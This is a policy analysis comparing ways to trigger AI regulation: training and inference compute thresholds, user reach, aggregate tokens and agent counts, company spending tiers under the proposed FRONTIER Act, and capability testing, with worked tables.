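The other part of Ord's argument concerns inference that a developer runs before release. The developer lets a model reason at length or make many attempts, then trains a new model on the best results. The new model can produce similar answers without the extra inference, and the developer can repeat the cycle with it. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

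Ord cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind trained in 2017, as evidence that the cycle can work. In each round the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible continuations before every move, and then trained its network to predict what the search would choose. After 40 days it had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier AlphaGo version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Even without the search, the final network played at 3,055, the level of a professional.

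Good results are easy to select in Go because each game has a definite winner, but most work has no such test. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet been seen to succeed with this method on language models, and that it might stall for several reasons. Ruiloba Portilla finds this part of the argument harder to dismiss than the part about deployment, although his evidence is circumstantial. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year, with wide variation between score levels. Cheaper inference lowers the cost of producing training data in bulk.

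This inference is much easier to include in a threshold than deployment inference, because the developer runs it and can record it before release. Europe already counts it, including samples the developer generates and discards. According to Epoch AI, President Biden's order did not count synthetic data. California's definition covers the original run and later modifications but does not mention generated data.

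Using inference to generate training data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, it took about a quarter of the model's pretraining compute.

The European total still leaves out the compute used to train any larger "teacher" model that a new model learns from, which can hide the source of much of the new model's ability. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering a student model whenever its teacher was above the threshold, whether or not the teacher was released. This rule would not require estimating how much ability the student gained from the teacher.

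Even if compute is counted correctly, the regulator may remain uninformed. On Ord's reading, the AI Act requires oversight only once a developer places its model on the European market, so a laboratory could go through several cycles and use the results itself without anyone outside knowing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis in which Matteo Pistillo argues that the Act also covers systems used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how those duties would apply to inference.

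### Proposals for counting deployment inference

Ord suggests keeping the pretraining threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference. This avoids his own objection, because how a model is trained doesn't depend on its users. He worries that a second threshold would make the rule more complex and less clear.

The lower threshold might also cover nearly every serious developer. In 2025, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues could already name seven companies with reasoning models, so the lower threshold could become the one that usually applies. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organizations with a model above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024, and fewer than 20 with one above 10^25. Regulators could handle that many organizations if the law required only notification.

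Pistillo and Villalobos treat deployment inference as a legal loophole and would close it by conversion. They start from a normal amount of inference per request for a model of a given size. If the developer uses more, the law would convert the excess into the training compute it replaces and add that to the model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 per request. A thousandfold increase, to 10^14, is worth about 100 times the training compute, so the law would treat the model as one trained with 10^26, and the European duties would apply. (They print 10^15, which is a ten-thousandfold increase, but convert it as a thousandfold one.)

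The normal amount, 10^11 FLOP, is a problem because a model with 50 billion parameters needs roughly that much for a single token. A 1,000-token answer, about the length of a long email, would count as a thousand times the normal amount. A workable rule would first have to define an ordinary request, and requests have been getting longer. Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP could come within reach of the thresholds in mathematics and coding. They doubt that many developers would use this loophole, since every answer would cost more.

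Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a formula, which they call straightforward but imperfect:

C_OOM = a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf)

Here C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and a and b are weights they leave open. Possible values, taken from Ord's rule, are a = 1 and b = 0.7. To keep the result on the same scale as existing thresholds, suppose the law counts only inference beyond an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens. The table applies the formula on this basis to the earlier example of a model with 100 billion active parameters and 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The logarithm of its training compute is 24.95, and each tenfold increase in tokens adds 0.7 to the result.

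| Tokens spent on one task | Weighted total | Equivalent training compute | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.95 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | None |
| 10,000 | 25.65 | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP | European |
| 100,000 | 26.35 | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP | European and state |
| 10 million | 27.75 | 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP | European and state |

The same model passes no threshold or all of them, depending on what one user does with it. The result depends just as much on the assumed length of an ordinary answer. If that were 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the model would need ten times as many tokens to reach each level. Under the formula, capability also rises with every further tenfold increase in tokens, even where experiments find that performance has leveled off or dropped. The formula could help a regulator estimate how capable a model might become with more inference, but a developer could not use it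 to work out before release whether the law applied.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers a broader total that includes all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. Cloud companies would watch for inference that exceeded the model's training compute by a set amount. Unless the user was trusted or authorized, the companies would report it to regulators, who could then investigate. Caputo accepts that this would be more intrusive than counting training runs, because someone would have to learn what the compute was for. He also warns that it might not work if dangerous results do not require extraordinary amounts of compute.

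His worry seems justified for the example model, whose inference compute equals its training compute after 45 trillion tokens. An agent that spends 100 million tokens on one problem, the largest budget in the experiments above, uses less than a four-hundred-thousandth of that and would go unnoticed. A hundred million people asking everyday questions would pass the mark in 45 days. The model would be flagged because it was popular, although answering those questions had made it no more capable than it was at release.

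## The case for triggers based on use: people reached, tokens served and agents run

A regulator may have reasons to monitor a popular model even though it isn't necessarily a capable one. Millions of people may rely on its answers, and a fault that would hardly matter in a little-used model can recur thousands of times a day. People who want use to count towards oversight may mean how many people interact with a model (its reach), how much computation goes into running it (its aggregate inference), or how much work agents do with it. These measures can give very different results. For example, a laboratory with 2,000 employees and no customers could put as many tokens through its models as a chatbot with 100 million users.

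### Reach in the AI Act

European law already takes reach into account, though not as an automatic trigger. Annex XIII of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. Five describe the model itself, including its number of parameters, training data and benchmark results. The sixth is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. The seventh is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

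The presumption that applies at 10,000 business users settles only one criterion, and the Commission still has to decide whether the model takes on the heavier duties. The number of business users is also a rough guide to how many people use a model, since a freelance translator and a bank with 50,000 employees each count as one. It could also include customers of a cloud company who have never tried the model, because the test is whether the model is available to them.

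Under the AI Act, the Commission can already consider how widely people use a model, because Annex XIII includes user numbers among its criteria. However, no number of tokens or users starts a duty by itself. Ansari's table of compute thresholds lists the Act as "silent" on inference, which is a fair description of the 10^25 presumption as far as customers' use is concerned.

It is less clear whether reach alone could justify a designation. Recital 111 of the Act would treat a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the market due to its reach. Article 3(65), however, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, not to override them. If the Commission designated a popular but mediocre model, the developer could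 therefore argue that the model has no such capabilities. The Commission could reply that the phrase "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" the Act's capability test, in Annex XIII, would make little sense if impact never mattered separately.

### Turning reach into a number

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025) gives the most detailed plan for measuring reach. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

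They are concerned about gradual influence. A chatbot affects what information its users see and how subjects are presented to them. If it tends to argue against regulating AI, it may sway a few of the people who ask. That hardly matters with a thousand users, but with fifty million it could shift public opinion. They give similar examples involving gender stereotypes in stories, American cultural norms and misleading answers about climate change. A model can cause any of these problems without being at the frontier of capability.

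Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, meaning they give it an input and it responds. Typing a question into a chatbot counts, as does sending a request from a program. They exclude indirect exposure, such as reading an article that a model wrote, because counting it would put practically every internet user within reach of every major model.

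The definition makes counting feasible, but it excludes some of the people a model affects most, such as someone whose bank refuses a loan on the model's advice but who never interacts with the model. The study also leaves out where people use a model, so a doctor who consults it about a patient counts the same as a student who asks it for a poem.

The counting method depends on how people get access. For a website or app with accounts, the company that runs it would count the registered users who send a particular model more than N requests within a set period, such as a month. Where people don't need an account, it would count IP addresses, which is less exact because one person may use several. Röttger and colleagues don't set N, but they want it above one, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users.

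Other customers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The company would count those who make more than N requests. Röttger and colleagues prefer this to counting access keys, because one customer can create many keys, and to counting requests, because one customer can make millions. But a single API customer may run an app with millions of users, so Röttger and colleagues would make the company behind the app report its users too.

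Suppose a developer's chatbot has 3 million monthly users, and another 2,000 customers use the same model through the API. One of those customers runs an app with 4 million users. The developer reports 3,002,000 users, the app company reports 4 million, and the regulator's total is 7,002,000. If a million people use both the chatbot and the app, the true figure is about 6 million. Röttger and colleagues expect the effect of double counting to be negligible, but it might matter for a model near a threshold, because a regulator that receives only totals can't work out the overlap.

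Every company that makes a model available would submit the reports monthly, whether or not it developed the model. If only developers reported, the regulator would miss most users of open models, which many companies host. Röttger and colleagues rejected two alternatives to company reports. Downloads, search volumes and social media mentions measure a model's popularity but not how many people use it in a given month. Surveys fail because people often know which chatbot they use but not which model and version it runs.

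Röttger and colleagues propose two thresholds. The reporting threshold applies to a company and counts the users of all its general-purpose models together. They expect it to be in the thousands, which would require hundreds of companies to report. The trigger threshold applies to a model and counts its users across all companies. It would probably be in the millions, and passing it would make reach a relevant factor in deciding whether the model has systemic risk. A hosting company with 20,000 users would therefore have to report, but its small user base would not in itself bring any model under the heavier duties.

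Nobody outside the companies has the figures needed to set either threshold well. Röttger and colleagues suggest having the companies start reporting these figures several months before any duties depend on them, then using the data to choose the thresholds. They don't address whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

They also concede that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". They think the harms from reach are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but much more certain. People already use these models so widely that the harms "are almost certainly materialising right now", through ordinary use rather than deliberate misuse.

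Given that concession, a user count alone is a poor substitute for training compute in a law aimed at catastrophes, such as California's. The problem is less serious in Europe, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

Even in Europe, the existing duties are poorly suited to models regulated for how many people use them. The third draft of the code of practice, the latest version when Röttger and colleagues wrote, selected four types of systemic risk for developers to address, all arising from frontier capabilities. Some of its duties would make little sense for a weak but popular model. Protecting the model's parameters from theft, for example, would do nothing to reduce political bias in its answers. Röttger and colleagues think most of the duties are general enough to work anyway, since a developer could include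 tests for bias in the same report as tests for dangerous capabilities. A legislator starting afresh could give widely used models a separate, lighter set of duties.

They list further drawbacks of a reach test without weighing them against the benefits. The test would cover more companies and could draw attention away from the most dangerous models. Regulators would need expertise in social effects as well as security, and the law could become more contentious where people see bias as a political matter rather than a safety one.

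### User tests already in force

The EU counts users of online platforms under its Digital Services Act, and two Asian countries now have AI rules with thresholds for user numbers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires some foreign AI companies with no address or office there to appoint a domestic representative. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a company may have to do so if it had at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in total revenue the previous year, at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in revenue from AI services, or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

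The lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, adds a fourth test, a previous fine for disobeying certain government orders. Meeting any one of the four is enough. A service with many Korean users can therefore be covered even if it earns little, though this should be rare because the revenue threshold for AI services is so low. A service with exactly a million daily users meets that threshold once it earns 10,000 won, or about $6.60, per daily user per year. The user count adds only services that earn less than that, such as a free chatbot without much advertising.

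The duty is also light. The representative gives the government the results of a frontier developer's safety measures, asks it to confirm whether a product counts as "high-impact", and helps the company keep its safety documents accurate. A company that fails to appoint a representative faces a fine of 20 million won, about $13,000. Korea also relies on training compute for the safety duties themselves. According to the International Trade Administration, the criteria include more than 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights.

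Compliance has been slow. In *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*, 이 (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea that only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and completed the filing by August 7. Google was still correcting its application and OpenAI had not finished. People in the industry suggested that companies already in regular contact with the ministry saw no urgency, and that some were waiting to see whether the law would change. The government is also deferring most fines for at least a year. None of these explanations involves difficulty in counting users, so the delay is little evidence of whether a user test can work.

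A separate Korean consumer-protection rule sets its user threshold at a million a month. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, reports that the country's Fair Trade Commission issued guidelines in November requiring qualifying overseas platforms, including OpenAI, to appoint representatives by January 21. A million users a month is much easier to reach than a million a day, because someone who visits only once a month still counts as one user.

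China's test covers a narrower group of products. Its interim measures on human-like interaction services, in force since July 15, 2026, apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't offer such interaction. A provider that reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator.

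Besides growth, the full text, translated in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires an assessment when a provider launches a service or adds a human-like feature, when new technology changes the service significantly, when the service may threaten national security or the public interest, and in any other circumstances the authorities specify. A provider therefore undergoes its first assessment before it has any users, and must undergo another once the service has grown enough to meet the user test. The assessment must cover the number of users, their ages and the time they spend on the service, as well as how the provider responds to users in crisis. Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can inspect a provider that has skipped its assessment.

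A user count suits this purpose better than it suits most AI laws, because the Chinese authorities are worried about people becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and a user count measures how many people could become dependent. Assessing the service at launch also avoids the main weakness of a user count, which is that it can't trigger a duty until many people have been exposed.

The measures have had visible effects, though not because of the threshold. *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋 and 温, 2026) reports that the chatbots Doubao and Qianwen shut down their features for building custom characters on the day the measures took effect. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributed the closures to high compliance costs and uncertainty about the risks. He thought the definition of continuing emotional interaction was too vague for companies to know which services it covered. A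 precise user count doesn't help much if a company can't tell whether the law applies to its product.

| Rule or proposal | What it counts | Level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU with access to the model | 10,000 | The Commission presumes a high market impact when considering designation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Average daily users in Korea over three months | 1 million | A foreign company without a Korean office appoints a representative |
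| China's measures on human-like services | Registered users, or monthly active users | 1 million, or 100,000 | The provider assesses the service's safety and reports to the provincial regulator |
| Röttger and colleagues, reporting threshold | Users of all of a company's general-purpose models | Thousands | The company reports user numbers every month |
| Röttger and colleagues, trigger threshold | Users of one model across all companies | Millions | Reach becomes a factor in deciding whether the model has systemic risk |

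### Aggregate inference

A user count gives the same weight to someone who asks a few questions a month as to someone who uses a model all day, as long as both pass the minimum number of requests. Aggregate inference rises with how much each person uses the model. Caputo proposes something close to a trigger based on aggregate inference, in which cloud companies would look for inference that exceeded a model's training compute by a set amount. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues think it is wise to include inference in any measure of performance, but their formula concerns what a model can do rather than how much people use it.

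*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, warns, as Ord does, that extra inference can undermine training thresholds. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The poster also argues that safety tests run with a small inference budget become outdated when users get a larger one, and that auditors often can't see a model's reasoning, or can't rely on it when they do see it.

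Caparelli Piochi proposes a reform for each problem. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for a single model call. They would test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget available in deployment. For high-risk applications, they would also keep full records of the model's reasoning, which auditors could see on request. None of these reforms sets a threshold for aggregate inference.

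The declared budget is also a poor guide to total inference, because an agent can make as many calls as its user pays for. With a limit of 100,000 tokens per call, 500 calls can use 50 million tokens. Caparelli Piochi recognizes that a single agent's task can involve hundreds of calls, and warns that aggregate inference can far exceed the compute used for training. A single task is very unlikely to use that much, but many agents or users together could, and a limit on each call doesn't restrict their combined use.

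The poster presents the reforms as technical annexes to the European code of practice. If they went into the code's section on models with systemic risk, they could still miss a model like DeepSeek-R1. The declaration would be more useful as a light duty for every general-purpose model, since developers already know the limits they set for customers.

An aggregate threshold would need a level and a unit. If a legislator applied the European figure of 10^25 FLOP to a year of inference, the earlier example model, with 100 billion parameters, would reach the threshold after 50 trillion tokens, or about 137 billion a day. That is enough for about 14 million people using 10,000 tokens each per day. A model with a tenth as many parameters could serve ten times as many people, about 137 million, before reaching the threshold.

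A small model can process more tokens than a large one before reaching a threshold in FLOP, because it uses less computation per token, and small models may be the most popular. Tokens are the better unit for measuring how much of the world's writing and programming a model does, because they don't depend on the model's size. FLOP has some merit if the concern is how much work the strongest models do, since larger models tend to be more capable. But as models became more efficient, they would gradually fall below a threshold in FLOP while doing the same work, just as more efficient training lets models fall below the existing training thresholds.

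The law would also have to specify whose inference it counted. Ansari distinguishes the developer of a model from the company that runs it, the people who use it, and those who fine-tune it or build software around it. The developer is the obvious company to regulate during training, but once a model is running, several companies may be involved in each request. Counting inference by model would require reports from every company that hosts the model, much like the reach study's user counts. Counting by company would be simpler and would cover cloud companies that run other developers' models, but it would combine a powerful model's output with that of many weak ones.

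Cloud companies are a natural source for the figures. Ansari cites proposals by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for compute providers to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, as banks do with theirs. Extending this to inference is difficult because training customers are few and book large amounts of computing for weeks at a time, while inference arrives as huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs. Ansari concludes that nobody has worked out how to run such checks for inference.

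### Agents and internal use

A user count measures how many people give a model instructions, but agents are meant to do a lot of work with few instructions. Suppose each of the 2,000 employees in the laboratory mentioned earlier supervises 50 agents, and each agent reads and writes 10 million tokens a day. Together, the 100,000 agents use a trillion tokens a day, as much as 100 million people using 10,000 tokens each, but the model still reaches only 2,000 people. That count would stay the same if the laboratory doubled the number of agents or let them all change its software without asking.

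Röttger and colleagues' figure is low, even though it includes employees who use a model on a company's private network, because they set out to measure harm that works by changing what people believe. An agent that deletes a database or sends money to the wrong account can do harm even if nobody reads its output.

The next table applies three invented thresholds to four invented cases, all of which use the example model. The thresholds are a million people reached a month, 10^25 FLOP of inference a year and 10,000 agents running at once.

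| Case | People | Tokens a day | Agents at once | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 100 million | 1 trillion | None | People, inference |
| Companion app | 2 million | 10 billion | None | People |
| Laboratory using its own model | 2,000 | 1 trillion | 100,000 | Inference, agents |
| Start-up running agents on another developer's model | 20 | 20 billion | 20,000 | Agents |

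The user tests now in law are unlikely to cover the laboratory or the start-up. Annex XIII counts registered users, and Korea counts daily users in the country. China's measures apply to services offered to the public, which Latham & Watkins thinks probably excludes services for internal use or research and development.

A trigger based on total inference would cover the laboratory, but the total would not show what the model was doing. A trillion tokens a day could come from agents writing the company's software or from a model producing training text for its successor. Letting agents operate the company's computers is different from producing text that nobody acts on, so a trigger based on agents would have to measure what they do.

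A trigger based on agents could count the agents running at once, the total hours they run, or the actions they take with tools. The number of agents is the easiest measure to explain, but it depends on how an agent is defined. One agent can divide a job among several subagents, and a company could reasonably count that as one agent or several. Total hours have the same problem. Actions are closer to what might cause harm, but a plain total would count opening a web page the same as making a payment. A law could count only certain kinds of action, such as spending money, changing software that is in use, or sending messages outside the company.

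Counting any of these requires records. One possibility is an agent identifier, a label that an agent presents to the websites and programs it deals with, showing that it is an AI and who operates it. A website could count visits by agents, and an investigator could trace a harmful act to the operator. Another possibility is an activity log, in which the operator records each command an agent runs, each file it changes and each message it sends. Outsiders see an identifier only when an agent contacts them, so identifiers wouldn't help with agents that never leave a company's own network. For those, a regulator would depend on the company's logs.

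A trigger could count only agents' actions, without requiring the reasoning records that Caparelli Piochi proposes. Auditors would need those records to find out why an agent did something, and operators don't systematically keep the reasoning that an agent spreads across many calls, copies and tools. But Caparelli Piochi acknowledges in the poster that written reasoning may not reflect what determined the model's output, a problem that counting only actions could avoid. Regulators are starting to treat agents as a separate subject. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao includes agents among the subjects of three regulatory developments in China in July 2026.

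SB 53 requires large developers to give California summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their models internally, but these summaries may not show how much the developers use the models. A company that doubled the number of agents it ran between two summaries might not have to mention it unless it had also reassessed the risk. The statute also refers to using a model "extensively internally" without putting a number on "extensively".

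The summaries could include a few activity figures, such as tokens used internally, the hours that agents ran and the share of agents that could act without a person's approval. That would be a modest addition for companies that already report, and it would give legislators data for choosing a threshold later. But it wouldn't affect the start-up in the table, which isn't a frontier developer.

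## The case for looking at the company or at tested capability

Training compute, users, tokens and agents all describe a model or what people do with it. A law could instead apply to companies based on their size, usually measured by how much they spend on developing AI. Or it could apply to the developers of models found to be dangerous in testing.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They aren't committed to that figure and suggest that a legislator could count only spending on compute.

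Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that training compute is becoming harder to define. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated work should count twice. If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold, legislators would have to decide whether the law covers the second model. And if models go on learning after release, all the computation they do for customers might count as training, and the distinction between training compute and inference would disappear. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer such questions, but states might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to exploit the gaps.

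They also argue that a rule based on individual models could miss dangers that don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a laboratory's safety systems. A developer might own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be more dangerous together. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model.

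Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American regulators largely supervise the bank rather than each product, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve products one at a time, because what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes it riskier. Like banks, AI developers keep running their products after selling them. The argument comes close to the case for counting use when Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on, where one successful attack could cause failures across the economy even if the model had no catastrophic abilities of its own.

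Their sample trigger doesn't measure that reliance, because it counts only the cost of developing and training models. A trigger based on all spending on AI compute, including the chips that serve customers, would come much closer. It would roughly measure training and aggregate inference together, in dollars.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject "use-based" regulation, by which they mean rules for particular uses of AI. Their main example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They think an employer might have had to write both before advertising a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A trigger based on total users or tokens would avoid this problem because it would apply to a few large companies and not to the employer.

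A more serious problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan's own proposal is that dangerous capabilities may become cheap to develop. A company could then spend far less than $1 billion to build a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, but they think the largest developers would still need special oversight.

Ball had earlier been more tolerant of compute thresholds. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called them fine for making the leading laboratories talk to the government about their plans, but objected to using them for rules that impose real costs.

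### The FRONTIER Act

A bill now in Congress goes part of the way towards regulating companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that two House members proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The bill grew out of the earlier discussion draft of the Great American AI Act and went to two House committees.

Progress since then has been slow. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. By September 17, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

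The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. It then sorts developers above it into three tiers by their revenue and AI development spending, including those of affiliates, over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A public report on each new model; serious incidents reported within 72 hours |
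| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework; a yearly outside audit of whether the company follows it; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | A licensed outside body assesses whether the safeguards are adequate, reporting at least every six months |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports the criticism that the state law's thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". The FRONTIER Act's tiers partly address this, because a growing developer would take on duties in stages.

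Development spending means money spent on AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", which doesn't include the cost of serving customers. Revenue rises with use, but a company has to pass both tests to enter a higher tier, so serving more people can't move it up unless it also spends enough on development.

The next table shows what this means for four invented companies. Amounts are in billions of dollars over three years, spread evenly. The column headed "either test" follows a proposal by Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. He supports the bill but would put any frontier developer that passed either the revenue test or the spending test in the top tier.

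| Company | Largest training run | Revenue | Development | Serving | FRONTIER Act | Top tier with either test | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a popular chatbot | 2 × 10^26 | 12 | 6 | 9 | Large | Yes | Covered |
| Laboratory with no products | 2 × 10^26 | 0 | 12 | 0 | Lowest tier | Yes | Covered |
| Developer with efficient training methods | 8 × 10^25 | 40 | 20 | 15 | Not covered | No | Covered |
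| Cloud company running others' models | None | 30 | 0 | 20 | Not covered | No | Not covered |

The chatbot developer spends $15 billion on AI, but only $6 billion of it counts. It therefore has to hire an auditor to check that it follows its own safety framework, but nobody has to assess whether the framework is good enough. King's change would move it into the top tier because of its revenue. He designed the change for companies like the laboratory in the second row, which can spend over $10 billion before it earns anything. The drawback is that training one model above 10^26 would put a supermarket chain straight into the top tier because of its grocery sales.

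A company could also leave the top tier by shifting spending from development to serving customers. Suppose a developer has spent $4 billion a year on development for three years, a total of $12 billion, and then cuts this to $2 billion a year. Just over a year later, its total for the previous 36 months would fall below $10 billion, and it would drop to the middle tier even if its models had twice as many users as before.

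Internal use is different, because the cost of running agents that help to build the next model is arguably a development cost, but it may not add much to the total. The laboratory in the earlier example runs 100,000 agents, which together use a trillion tokens a day on a model with 100 billion parameters. At the speed and price assumed earlier, that takes about 110,000 GPU-hours a day and costs about $80 million a year. Real costs would probably be higher, since chips that generate text are seldom so fully used. Even at twice the price, three years of this work would come to less than half of the $1 billion needed for the middle tier.

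Spending figures also arrive late. A new laboratory that spent $400 million a month on development would take 25 months to reach $10 billion, and would then have another 90 days to hire the outside body. It could train several generations of models in that time. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample avoids most of this delay by counting planned spending, so it would cover the same laboratory from its first month, although a laboratory can revise its plans more easily than its past spending.

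Companies may also have some freedom in how they classify their spending, because the same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next, and the same engineers may work on both. A company slightly above $10 billion would gain by classifying more of those costs as serving. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, so at least one developer can separate the two. A regulator would still need a standard method and someone to check the results.

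Splitting the spending among several companies should be harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labor law already treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. The bill's wording needs fixing, though, because it defines affiliates only by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly.

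A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. King would allow changes in both directions. As the bill stands, the efficient developer in the table would not be covered until Congress passed another law or the company trained a larger model.

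The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. States could still regulate the companies and people who deploy and use AI. The ban covers these duties whatever the trigger, so a state couldn't get around it by selecting developers by their number of users. A state could probably require the cloud company in the table to report how much inference it runs, as long as the purpose wasn't one reserved to the federal government.

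California has also been cautious about letting officials change its thresholds. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published in November 2026 on how to implement SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. (Ball was one of the study's advisers and has since joined OpenAI, and one of its writers has joined Anthropic.) The study treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence, with companies disclosing what they know and public bodies checking it. By that standard, a good trigger would cover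 the companies whose evidence the state most needs. The study warns that California will have to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. Much of the evidence of such automation would come from agents working inside laboratories, some of which may have few customers or little revenue.

### Testing the model

If the worry is what a model can do, a regulator could test it. In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and score the results. A law could impose duties once a model reaches a certain score, regardless of how much it cost to train or how many people use it.

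King proposes adding a capability test to the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold. A model would also count as a frontier model if it scored high enough on any of several benchmarks, which the Commerce Department would choose and update. That could cover the efficient developer in the table. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to work with industry on a new definition. That definition would depend on the capabilities relevant to the risks and would change as models improved.

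The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the threshold in California's SB 53 would not have covered DeepSeek's latest models at the time, although CAISI's tests indicated that they were far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). These tests measured weak defenses rather than dangerous abilities, but a regulator might want to know about both.

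DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so CAISI could test them without the company's help. Most leading American developers keep theirs private. A regulator would need access to such a model to find out whether the law covered it, but might have no right to demand access until the law covered the developer. The law therefore needs some other criterion to decide which developers must let the regulator examine their models.

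Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that leaving the testing to developers would reward them for not looking, because a developer that never tested its model for skill with biological weapons would have no result to report. They add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that such properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. They would cautiously consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities.

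Waiting until release can also be too late, since a developer may already have been using the model internally for months. Because the score depends on how much inference the testers allow, a model that fell short of the threshold in a test with little inference might cross it later, when a customer used more.

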